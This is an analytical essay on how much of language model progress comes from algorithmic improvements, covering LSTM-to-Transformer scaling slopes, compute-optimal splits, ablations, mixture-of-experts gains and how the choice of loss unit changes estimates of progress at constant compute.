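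The two lines would meet at around $5 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP if extended to lower compute, and the LSTM would be better below that point. This is too far below the fitted range to be a real prediction, but Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than their predecessors in small runs and better in large ones.

### Dividing the budget between parameters and text

The other scale-dependent improvement they identify is a correction to the rule for dividing compute between parameters and training text, not a new architecture.

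Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best number of parameters grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the number of tokens as $C^{0.27}$. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow roughly as $C^{0.5}$, so ten times the compute would increase each about 3.2-fold. Under the earlier rule, the ratio of recommended to best model size therefore grows as $C^{0.23}$, or about eightfold for every 10,000-fold increase in compute.

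Several features of the original experiments pushed the exponent up. Kaplan and colleagues didn't count embedding parameters, which turn each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers. Embeddings make up a larger share of small models than of large ones, so the count without them grows faster than the full count. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), a study of networks whose units communicate in discrete pulses, compares three ways of counting parameters. Leaving out the embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues did, gives an exponent of 0.748, close to their 0.73. With this count, the best number of tokens per parameter appears to fall from 25 at the smallest compute budget to about 5 at the largest.

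The training schedule was another problem. Kaplan and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps, however long the run was. This warm-up takes up much of a short run, so at low compute it favors very small models, which can take more steps with the same compute. As a result, the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it really does. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, changed these choices one at a time. To match Hoffmann and colleagues' result fully, they also had to tune the learning rate, the batch size and an optimizer setting separately for each model size.

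Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the corrected rule instead of measuring it in new training runs. The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues is enough to derive it. Let $R_K(C)$ be the reducible loss when a developer follows the Kaplan rule:

$$R_K(C) = \frac{A}{N_K^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_K^{\beta}}, \qquad N_K \propto C^{0.73}, \quad D_K = \frac{C}{6N_K}$$

Let $R_*(C) = kC^{-a}$ be the reducible loss with the best division, where $a$ is now the exponent $\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. The well-divided run needs only $(k/R_K)^{1/a}$ FLOP to match the other, so the gain is

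$$\frac{C}{(k/R_K(C))^{1/a}} = \left(\frac{R_K(C)}{R_*(C)}\right)^{1/a}$$

A special case makes this easier to see. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the best division makes the penalties for limited size and limited text equal too. A model that is $r$ times the best size at the same compute trains on $r$ times less text, so the gain becomes

$$\left(\frac{r^{\alpha}+r^{-\alpha}}{2}\right)^{2/\alpha}$$

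With $\alpha = 0.35$, the gain is 1 when the model is the right size, 1.18 when it is twice or half that size, and 3.7 when it is about 7.5 times that size.

The gain from correcting the Kaplan rule therefore first shrinks and then grows as compute increases. At very low compute, the rule recommends models that are too small. Its recommended size grows faster than the best size, so the two match at some budget, where the correction gains nothing. Above that budget, the recommended models are too large. At very large budgets, almost all of the excess loss comes from training on too little text, and the Kaplan rule has a scaling exponent of only $0.27\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.37, this is about 0.10, compared with about 0.18 for the best division of compute between model size and text, so the correction eventually makes the loss curve steeper, as the change of architecture did.

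Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at 3.7-fold for the compute of 2023, which they set at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The NeurIPS version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives only 1.6-fold at the size of PaLM, which used far more compute. As a rough check, the refitted coefficients of Besiroglu and colleagues imply that the best division of Gopher's compute would have given a gain of about 2. All three are small next to the gain attributed to the Transformer, so this disagreement has little effect on the overall result.

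### Reconstructing the total for 2023

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from the LSTM to a Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule gave a 352-fold efficiency gain at 2023 compute levels. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the corrected division of compute between model size and training data, and by 2.6 for scale-independent improvements, gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

Since the gains multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. The two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,309-fold, and the logarithm of 1,309 is 88% of the logarithm of 3,360. The switch to the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. By this measure, algorithmic progress came mostly from two changes whose benefits grew as developers used more compute.

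The total was 6,930-fold in the first version of the paper and in Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICML conference. The table compares the paper's two versions.

| Compute-equivalent gain | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| All tested changes, at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| The same, at about $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP | 26 | 29 |
| LSTM to Transformer, extrapolated to 2017 | 91 | 77 |
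| LSTM to Kaplan Transformer, extrapolated to 2023 | 725 | 352 |
| Corrected division of compute, 2023 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Scale-independent improvements | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total for 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |

Between the versions, the gains at small scale rose, but the extrapolated total fell by half. The gain grew 4.1-fold between the first two rows in the first version and grows 3.7-fold in the current one. Extrapolating from there to 2023 compute means repeating that growth nearly four times, so a small change in the slopes outweighs the larger starting gains.

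If the true figure is 22,000, a total of 3,360 leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could account for it. But the 22,000 covers the nine years from 2014, while the reconstruction that gives 3,360 starts in 2012. Over eleven years, a halving time of eight months would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, leaving a factor of about 28 unexplained.

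Agreement with the historical estimate would be weak evidence for scale-dependence. The slow end of the NeurIPS version's interval is a halving time of 22 months, which gives only a 30-fold gain over nine years. The small-scale total of 76 would more than account for that gain, leaving no discrepancy for scale-dependence to explain. The evidence for scale-dependence therefore has to come from the measured slopes.

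### How far can the fitted lines go?

The slopes come from models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. This is a narrow range of compute, about two and a half orders of magnitude, since compute grows with the square of model size when the amount of text is proportional to the number of parameters. The reconstruction extends the lines about five orders of magnitude further. Epoch AI, commenting on the first version, calls this "heroically extrapolating" and points out that the strength of the scale-dependence might change with scale.

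The LSTM's line has to be extrapolated even further than the Transformer's. If an LSTM needs 3,360 times as much compute as a model trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, it needs about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Nobody has trained an LSTM with anywhere near that much compute.

Short extrapolations can be accurate. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* reports a measured loss of 2.76 nats for a run with ten times the compute of its largest fitted budget, close to the predicted 2.74. Predictions from this kind of formula generally get worse with distance, so this result doesn't show that they would be accurate over five orders of magnitude.

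Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, and the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The range is so wide because the gap changes the power $b/a-1$ in their formula. If the Transformer's exponent stays at 0.093, the narrower gap puts the LSTM's exponent at about 0.074 and lowers the power to 0.27, while the wider gap puts it at about 0.061 and raises the power to 0.54. Over seven orders of magnitude, this makes the total roughly seven times smaller or eleven times larger. Halving the original gap would give a total below 100.

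The 25% is a test value rather than a measured error, and the real uncertainty could easily be larger. Gundlach and colleagues support their Transformer exponent by comparing it with those of Porian and colleagues, which range from 0.092 to 0.106. That spread of 0.014 is more than half of the 0.026 gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents. Rounding alone also adds uncertainty, since exponents that round to 0.067 and 0.093 can make the gain grow by about 430-fold to 770-fold between $10^{15}$ and $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

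The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total on a log scale throughout the 25% range. If the slopes really differ, this supports the claim that the gain grew with compute. However, the figure of 3,360 is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

### Was the LSTM at its best?

The comparison depends heavily on how well the researchers trained the LSTM. With an exponent as low as 0.067, a 1% change in reducible loss corresponds to a 16% change in compute, so modestly better training settings look like a large reduction in compute.

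The appendix to the paper's first version describes an LSTM that reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended amount of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and 5.9 without it. With a loss floor of 1.9, that difference is equivalent to about eight times the compute, as much as the whole 7.9-fold gain at a loss of 5.3. The researchers found and used this improvement, but they may have missed others.

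Some other settings in that appendix also look unfavorable to the LSTM. It had a single layer, and the optimizer traced errors back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformer learned from all 128 tokens in each sequence. The runs were also limited to 40 tokens per parameter, so if LSTMs do best with more text than that, the runs stopped too early to find their best loss.

A handicap that increases the compute the LSTM needs by the same factor at every size would shift its line without changing the slope. The handicap would have to grow with model size to produce a false difference in slope. The 32-token limit could plausibly do that, since larger models may benefit more from distant text.

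The experiment may also understate the Transformer's advantage because its sequences were only 128 tokens long. Kaplan and colleagues trained both architectures on sequences of 1,024 tokens and found that the LSTM did as well as the Transformer on early tokens but fell behind on later ones. They also found that loss falls more steeply along the text in larger Transformers. The difference between early and late tokens is probably the best available explanation of why the gain would grow with scale. But they compared the architectures by number of parameters, so their result doesn't provide a compute-equivalent gain.

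The models are also so small that embeddings make up much of their parameter count. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a network width of 64, the embeddings alone have 3.2 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter counts because including them obscured the trend, and they dropped one-layer Transformers from their compute fits because those models did not follow the trend. Even so, they drew the wrong conclusion from small models about how best to divide compute, and the comparison between LSTMs and Transformers relies on models smaller than most of theirs.

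Gundlach and colleagues accept that undiscovered settings could shrink the gap or change the slopes. They note that researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well and that there is very little work on scaling LSTMs. An equally thorough search for better LSTM settings at every model size would be the most useful check on their result, though it would take a great deal of compute for larger models.

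### Evidence from other architectures

Earlier studies generally found that changing the architecture does not change the scaling exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) measured how error falls with more training data in several fields, including language modeling. Better models had lower error, but the exponents stayed about the same. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal et al., 2022) found the same in machine translation, even for a model that combined a Transformer with an LSTM.

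These results are only indirect evidence against a large change in slope, because both studies measured the exponent for data. The exponent for compute also depends on how loss falls with the number of parameters, so two architectures that gain equally from extra text could still have different exponents for compute if one gains more from extra parameters.

*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, between Transformers and xLSTM, a recent recurrent descendant of the LSTM. xLSTM's compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows with the square of the length. The 672 training runs covered models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and used between $2.8 \times 10^{18}$ and $8.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP each. The largest run used more compute than the level Gundlach and colleagues could reach only by extrapolation.

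Beck and colleagues found that the xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every level of compute they compared. At 22 tokens per parameter, the exponents were 0.047 for the xLSTM and 0.050 for the Transformer, and at higher ratios they differed by only 0.001 or 0.002. Beck and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor on the loss, so these exponents are not directly comparable with the 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues. The ratios between exponents are still informative, though. The Transformer's exponent was about 1.4 times the LSTM's in those experiments, but only about 1.06 times the xLSTM's in this comparison. If that small difference is real, it would roughly halve the xLSTM's advantage over the whole range of compute, but it may be noise.

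The size of the xLSTM's advantage deserves some caution. Beck and colleagues include researchers at NXAI, the company behind earlier xLSTM work, and they trained both architectures with a recipe derived from one for a 7-billion-parameter xLSTM. They also used sequences of 8,192 tokens, at which attention already takes a lot of compute, and they counted all of that compute. These choices could favor the xLSTM, but they don't explain why the two slopes are so similar. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, in which other architectures whose compute grows linearly with sequence length scaled about as well as Transformers.

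Unlike the LSTM of 2012, the xLSTM has a redesigned memory that can process many tokens in parallel during training, and it alternates memory layers with the same kind of feed-forward layers that a Transformer has. Its results therefore don't refute the finding that older LSTMs gained less from compute, but they make it unlikely that recurrence itself was the cause. The cause could be the design of the older memory, the small number of layers or the training settings. Changing these one at a time, starting from an LSTM and ending with an xLSTM, could show which is responsible.

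## Do the improvements made since the Transformer also grow with scale?

Between 2017 and 2023, researchers made many changes to the Transformer and how it was trained, most of them small. If the benefit of each change grew slightly with scale, together they could add a good deal to the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues tested the best-known changes with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to measure its contribution. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back one older part at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest that all the versions could reach. They tried several learning rates for each version.

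### What each change does

After each attention step, a Transformer passes every token through a feed-forward layer, which contains a simple nonlinear curve called an activation function. The older function, GeLU, pushes negative numbers towards zero. The newer one, SwiGLU, computes two versions of the input and uses one to control how much of the other gets through. Replacing GeLU with SwiGLU gave a gain of 1.17, after counting SwiGLU's extra parameters.

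Attention alone ignores the order of tokens, so the model needs a separate way to represent their positions. The original Transformer added sine and cosine values to each token's vector. Rotary encodings instead rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on position, so the comparison depends on the distance between tokens. Switching to rotary encodings gave a gain of 1.44. Gundlach and colleagues expect this gain to depend on the length of the text, and their sequences had only 128 tokens.

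Normalization rescales the numbers inside the network to keep them in a workable range. The original Transformer normalized after each layer, and later ones normalize before it. This change gave the largest gain, 1.87. Switching to RMSNorm, a form of normalization that skips one step, gave another 1.09.

The common learning-rate schedules, which set how quickly the learning rate falls during training, differed by less than 5%. The last test compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an optimizer that applies one learning rate to every parameter, with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter separately. AdamW's gain was 1.67, even with settings an earlier study had recommended for SGD.

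Compute savings measure only part of the value of these changes, because a method that saves little compute in a small run may still keep a large one from failing. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD once the batch size exceeded 128, and they note that RMSNorm and better schedules make training more stable.

### Why the gains don't multiply

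Four of these changes (activation function, positional encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule) separate the Modern Transformer from the Retro Transformer. If their gains multiplied, the Modern Transformer would need 3.55x less compute than the Retro Transformer, but the measured gain was only 1.33x. From the LSTM to the Modern Transformer, the individual gains multiply to 21.7x, but the measured gain was 7.9x.

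The second comparison adds almost nothing to the first. It multiplies a gain of about 6, for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, by the same 3.55, so the prediction is again too high by a factor of about 2.7.

The way Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains probably explains much of that factor. They measured the individual gains on models of a single size but calculated the 1.33 from lines fitted across many sizes. A footnote in their paper reports a gain of 2.7 from Retro to Modern based on individual training curves. The predicted 3.55 is only about 30% higher than that.

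They explain the remaining shortfall by comparing the model to a car. A Model T engine would probably work worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Replacing one part of a modern Transformer with its older version may likewise reduce performance by more than that part contributed to the overall progress.

Suppose, for example, that two changes save nothing separately but halve the compute when used together. Removing either one from the finished model doubles the compute it needs, so multiplying the two ablation results gives a fourfold gain when the real gain is twofold. Adding either one to the old model shows no gain. The shortfall therefore fits better with newer parts that depend on each other than with parts that have overlapping effects. If they do depend on each other, tests that start from the old model would understate the total.

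The combined gain seems to grow little with compute. The Retro Transformer's scaling exponent is 0.089 and the Modern Transformer's is 0.093, a difference that Gundlach and colleagues treat as negligible. If the difference is real, the gain would roughly double between $10^{15}$ FLOP and the compute level they use for 2023, whereas the gain over the LSTM grows several hundredfold over the same range. Transformers trained with SGD and AdamW also scaled almost alike, although the SGD runs were unstable.

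They conclude that none of the four changes has much effect on the exponent by itself. That is likely but doesn't strictly follow, since one change could make the line steeper while another made it flatter.

### Gains that shrink

Some improvements may help less in larger runs. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even hurt in small runs but help in large ones. They tested several of each kind in a small open-source version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

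Every run lasted 50,000 steps. The gain is the number of steps the baseline took to reach its final loss, divided by the number the altered model took to reach that same loss. If the altered model never reached it, the target for both models was the altered model's best loss.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
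| Rotary positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention reorganizes the attention calculation so the chip moves less data. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, but because it saves time rather than operations, its compute-equivalent gain is about 1. Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing stored values between parts of the attention mechanism, and sparse attention computes attention between each token and only some of the earlier ones.

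Sanderson and colleagues see the results as support for their two categories because the first three changes never hurt and the last two improved with size. But layer normalization and rotary positions, which they call compute-independent, lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size, and the combined gain fell by almost half. By their definition, a compute-independent change should help about as much at both sizes.

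The experiment is too small to establish either trend. It has only two model sizes, and both models trained for the same number of steps, so the larger one probably stopped further from its best loss. Some of the numbers also conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.42 against the baseline's 3.54, which should make its gain greater than 1, yet the reported gain is 0.96. Multi-query attention also had a slightly lower loss than the baseline, but its reported gain is 0.93.

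Multiplying the individual gains worked fairly well when Sanderson and colleagues added changes to an older baseline instead of removing them from a modern model. For the three changes together, multiplication predicts a gain of 3.65 in the smaller model and 1.92 in the larger one, close to the measured 3.48 and 1.80. The error from multiplying gains therefore seems to depend on which changes researchers combine and which model they start from.

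Filtering the training text may be a clearer case of a shrinking gain. According to Forethought, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that filtering helps at low compute but becomes less useful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. This may be because a small run can train on only the best text without running out, while a large run would have to repeat it. Such an improvement would keep its full value if compute had never grown, so measuring it at large scale would understate that value.

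### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

The most important disagreement is about mixture-of-experts models. These models replace each feed-forward layer with several smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters that a given token uses are called active parameters. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses all the parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues didn't train any mixture-of-experts models. They assumed a twofold gain from them at every scale, based on earlier comparisons, one of which concerned image recognition. This assumption accounts for most of the 2.6-fold gain from scale-independent improvements in their total for 2023, which is roughly 2 multiplied by the measured 1.33. Forethought argues that 2 is too low and that the gain grows with compute, citing estimates of 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20 at $10^{20}$.

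The figure of 7 comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025). This team at the Chinese company Ant Group trained over 300 models and measured "efficiency leverage", their term for the compute-equivalent gain over a dense model. For different compute budgets, they tuned the learning rate, the batch size and how compute was split between model size and training text. The gain rose as the share of active experts fell, and it also rose with compute.

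For a design that activates 3.1% of its experts, their fitted coefficients imply roughly

$$\text{gain} \approx 7.2\left(\frac{C}{10^{22}}\right)^{0.10}$$

where $C$ is the compute of the mixture-of-experts model. The gain is about 2.9 at $10^{18}$ FLOP, 4.5 at $10^{20}$ and 7.2 at $10^{22}$. It grows by about a quarter for every tenfold increase in compute, far more slowly than the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows 2.4-fold.

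The architecture experiments stopped at $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, so Tian and colleagues tested the prediction on a larger pair of models. One was a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used a little over 7 times as much compute, about the ratio of their active parameters. Their final losses differed by about 0.01 nats, which at this scale corresponds to about a fifth more compute on the curve that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted. Even if the mixture had the slightly higher loss, its compute gain would be close to a factor of 6.

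The 20-fold estimate has much weaker support. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) fitted loss curves to more than 100 runs and used them to calculate how much compute a dense model would need to match the best mixture-of-experts model. The feed-forward layers of the mixture-of-experts model had 64 times as many parameters as each token uses. The calculated gain is 20-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP and exceeds 40-fold above $10^{25}$ FLOP.

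Their largest mixture-of-experts model had 3.7 billion parameters, of which about 86 million were active. Training it on 130 billion tokens, the most they used, would take less than $10^{20}$ FLOP. The 20-fold figure therefore extrapolates to slightly more compute than they used for any of these models, and the 40-fold figure extrapolates to more than 100,000 times as much.

The fitted floor on the loss, 0.47 nats, is also suspiciously low. Other researchers' estimates for web text range from about 1.7 to 2.0. At $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the formula predicts a loss of 1.37, well below all of those floors. Differences in text and tokenizer could explain some of the gap, but the formula is a poor guide to very large runs.

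Tian and colleagues suggest that their gains are smaller because Krajewski and colleagues used the same training settings across their experiments, defined expert size differently and activated a smaller share of the experts. The smaller share can explain only a little of the difference. In Tian and colleagues' formula, activating one expert in 64 raises the gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP from about 4.5 to 5.5, far short of 20. The training settings are a more likely cause, because a poorly tuned dense baseline would inflate the gain.

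Both groups nevertheless find that the gain grows with compute, as does *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025), which draws on over 280 experiments. An influential 2022 study by Clark and colleagues had found that the advantage fades as models grow and eventually disappears, but it trained every model on 130 billion tokens, regardless of size. Krajewski and colleagues point out that mixtures need more text than dense models before they do well, so a fixed amount of text puts larger mixtures at a greater disadvantage. The advantage grows with model size when the amount of text also grows.

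These experiments can't show whether the advantage will grow indefinitely. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly change the scaling law's constants rather than its exponents, in which case the gain would level off.

Mixtures also need memory for all their parameters, including the inactive ones. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated that the best number of experts for a model that must fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes is at least 32 for a training budget of $10^{21}$ FLOP, 16 for $10^{22}$, 8 for $10^{23}$ and 1, meaning a dense model, for $10^{24}$. Larger budgets require more active parameters, which leave less memory for inactive experts. The growing advantage of mixtures therefore depends on memory growing along with compute.

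A gain of 2 may be reasonable for the years up to 2023, since the designs that reach a gain of 7 came later. But anyone extending the estimates of Gundlach and colleagues to the present should use a larger gain that increases with compute. At $10^{18}$ FLOP, these designs already achieve more than half of the sevenfold gain on a logarithmic scale, so small runs would benefit from them too.

### How much do the smaller changes add up to?

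Steven Byrnes (2026), an AI safety researcher, concludes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that very few changes to the core learning algorithm mattered. He gives most of the credit to the Transformer and to properly chosen settings, including the corrected split between parameters and text. He thinks the other changes to the algorithm together have probably reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He roughly estimates a factor of 3 from mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5 from the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and 2 from tricks they left out.

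He puts better data, methods for handling long texts and more efficient use of hardware in separate categories. He argues that hardware optimizations can't produce exponential progress for long, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress contributed about a factor of 4 a year. Byrnes calculates that Amodei must have in mind a total factor of at least 3,000 over seven years, and suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, a company that buys more chips may find that they sit idle more often. If it fixes the problem, it may count the fix as algorithmic progress even though it has already counted the extra chips as compute.

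As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original. He splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for optimizations and 8 for better data. The split fits his view, but he chose the numbers himself, and many other combinations also multiply to 600. The tests also don't measure pretraining loss.

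Byrnes's estimate relies heavily on the work of Gundlach and colleagues, so it shares the weaknesses of their ablations, which used tiny models and short texts. It is also unstable, since Byrnes raised it from 3–5 to 10 after readers commented on an earlier version. He says he has no experience training language models, and he couldn't quantify the effect of methods for long texts, some of which may lower the loss by giving the model more context.

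Mixture-of-experts models alone could push the total past his limit. Replacing his factor of 3 with the 7 that Tian and colleagues found gives a total of about 21, or about 46% a year over eight years. That is still far below Amodei's guess, but he can see improvements his company has never published. He describes finding many small gains of around 1.2x, some of around 2x and occasionally one of around 10x. Outsiders can't check those figures or tell at what scale his company measured them.

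## How much of the fall in loss would remain at constant compute?

The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed. Their fitted curves for these two architectures therefore allow a rough estimate of how far loss would have fallen without growth in compute. With $C$ in FLOP and a floor of 1.9 nats, the reducible losses are

$$R_{\text{LSTM}} = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}, \qquad R_{\text{Transformer}} = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

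### One fall in loss, two orders

Suppose developers start with an LSTM trained on $10^{18}$ FLOP and end with a Transformer trained on $10^{22}$ FLOP. Training compute passed those levels in about 2016 and 2023, according to the trend line that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. The following calculation uses the paper's rounded coefficients but does not appear in the paper. It extrapolates beyond the measured range, since the largest runs used at most a few times $10^{17}$ FLOP.

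| Reducible loss (nats) | $10^{18}$ FLOP | $10^{22}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.47 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 1.83 | 0.78 |

Loss falls by 1.70 nats in total from the LSTM at $10^{18}$ FLOP to the Transformer at $10^{22}$ FLOP. If compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, developers could still have switched to the Transformer, and loss would have fallen by 0.64 nats, or 38% of the total. The other 1.05 nats required more compute (the two parts don't add up exactly to the total because of rounding).

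If we take the two changes in the opposite order, giving the LSTM 10,000 times as much compute lowers its loss by 1.14 nats, and then switching to the Transformer lowers it by another 0.56, or 33% of the total reduction. That 0.56 is how much higher the loss of 2023's models would have been if nobody had invented the Transformer. For a world in which compute stops growing, only the first order applies.

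Neither order clearly assigns the interaction, the part of the fall that depends on both changes happening, to one change or the other. The Transformer alone removes 0.64 nats and extra compute alone removes 1.14, for a sum of 1.78. Together they remove only 1.70, so the interaction is about −0.09 nats. The negative sign seems odd at first, because if the Transformer helps more in larger runs, the two changes together should remove more than the sum of their separate effects.

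### Why the unit changes the answer

The oddity comes from measuring the fall in nats. The Transformer has 26% less reducible loss than the LSTM at $10^{18}$ FLOP and 42% less at $10^{22}$, so its proportional advantage grows. But the LSTM's own reducible loss falls from 2.47 to 1.33 nats over the same range, so the gap between the two shrinks from about 0.64 to 0.56 nats.

Taking the logarithm of reducible loss removes this effect, because equal proportional reductions then count equally. Using perplexity strengthens it, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss and so gives even more weight to early improvements, when the loss is still high. The table applies all three units to the same four predictions.

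| Unit | Whole fall | Transformer alone, at $10^{18}$ FLOP | Compute alone, with the LSTM | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 64.6 | 58% | 83% | −41% |
| Loss in nats | 1.70 | 38% | 67% | −5% |
| Logarithm of reducible loss | 1.16 | 26% | 53% | +21% |

The share of progress that remains at constant compute is 58%, 38% or 26%, depending on the unit used to measure progress. The models are the same in every row. A claim that "most" of the improvement would or wouldn't have happened at constant compute is therefore incomplete without a unit.

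The literal answer to the question about loss is 38%, but 26% is more useful for anyone who thinks in terms of compute, because on a power-law curve each equal step down in the logarithm of reducible loss requires multiplying compute by the same factor. An LSTM would need about $9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to match the Transformer at $10^{18}$, and about $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match it at $10^{22}$. Measured in LSTM compute, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer at constant compute accounts for about 2 of the 7.5 orders of magnitude, which is again 26%. The share is the same if effective compute is measured in Transformer FLOP.

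Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley method does, gives the Transformer almost the same share in nats (35%) and in logarithms (36%), but this agreement is a coincidence. In nats the Transformer's contribution is slightly larger when it comes first, while in logarithms it is much larger when it comes last (47% against 26%). The Shapley shares that Ho and colleagues calculated divide a fall in perplexity, which is another reason not to compare them with the 38%.

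### Which assumptions matter

The answer depends most on the year in which compute stops growing. This table varies the frozen compute budget but keeps the same end point, a Transformer trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP.

| Compute frozen at | Fall that remains (nats) | Share of the fall in nats | Share in log reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ FLOP | 0.56 | 22% | 12% |
| $10^{18}$ FLOP | 0.64 | 38% | 26% |
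| $10^{20}$ FLOP | 0.62 | 60% | 50% |

The Transformer lowers the loss by roughly 0.6 nats at each of these budgets. The share changes mainly because freezing compute earlier rules out more growth, so the total is larger. Only the first row has a starting budget within the fitted range.

Uncertainty about the LSTM's slope matters less here than it did for the 3,360-fold total. That total depends on how an LSTM would perform with far more compute than anyone has used to train one. Calculating the constant-compute share requires only three of the four losses in the example: both architectures at $10^{18}$ FLOP and the Transformer at $10^{22}$. The LSTM's loss at $10^{22}$ affects only the interaction and the second order. Rounding the coefficients also makes little difference. At the two losses where the paper reports gains of 7.9 and 29, the rounded curves give 6.8 and 25.

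The Transformer's loss at $10^{22}$ FLOP is the least reliable of the three numbers. The curve that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted to much larger models implies a reducible loss of about 0.32 nats at that budget, less than half of the 0.78 used above. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the texts, tokenizers and loss floors differ. But using 0.32 in the example lowers the share that remains to 30% in nats and 15% in logarithms. Tiny models may be a poor guide to how much a Transformer gains from four more orders of magnitude of compute.

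A better-tuned LSTM would also lower the share. If better settings halved the compute the LSTM needs, its loss at $10^{18}$ FLOP would be 2.36, and the switch would account for 34% of the fall in nats.

The example includes no improvement except the Transformer, and adding others raises the share of the fall that would remain. Tian and colleagues fitted a formula in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models is 2.9 at $10^{18}$ FLOP and 7.2 at $10^{22}$. Adding those gains to the Transformer's curve raises the remaining share to 45% when the fall is measured in nats and 30% when it is measured in logarithms, even though mixture-of-experts models help the large run more. Better training data that saved the same proportion of compute at every scale would raise the share further, since it would add the same amount to the logarithmic fall with and without growth in compute.

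If compute is frozen at $10^{18}$ FLOP, 30 to 45% of the fall in loss measured in nats remains in most of these variations, as does 15 to 30% of the fall in log reducible loss. These ranges come from a handful of trials that each changed one number, so they are narrower than the real uncertainty.

### Progress without invention

The same two curves also show how fast algorithmic progress can appear to be. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that compute for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. On their curves, that growth lowers a Transformer's reducible loss by 12% a year and an LSTM's by 9%.

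A difference of three percentage points becomes large when we convert it into compute. When the Transformer's compute grows 4.1-fold in a year, the LSTM's must grow 7.1-fold to reduce its loss as much. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore multiplied by 7.1/4.1, a rise of 73%. If the LSTM's compute grows 4.1-fold instead, the Transformer's needs to grow only 2.8-fold to keep up, and the gain rises by 48%. The measured gain thus grows by about half to three quarters every year without any new invention, depending on which model's budget we follow.

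Gundlach and colleagues give 63% a year, which lies between the two. The figure is the same in both versions of their paper, although the gain grows more slowly with compute in the current version's fits. At 63% a year, a tenfold gain becomes more than a hundredfold in five years.

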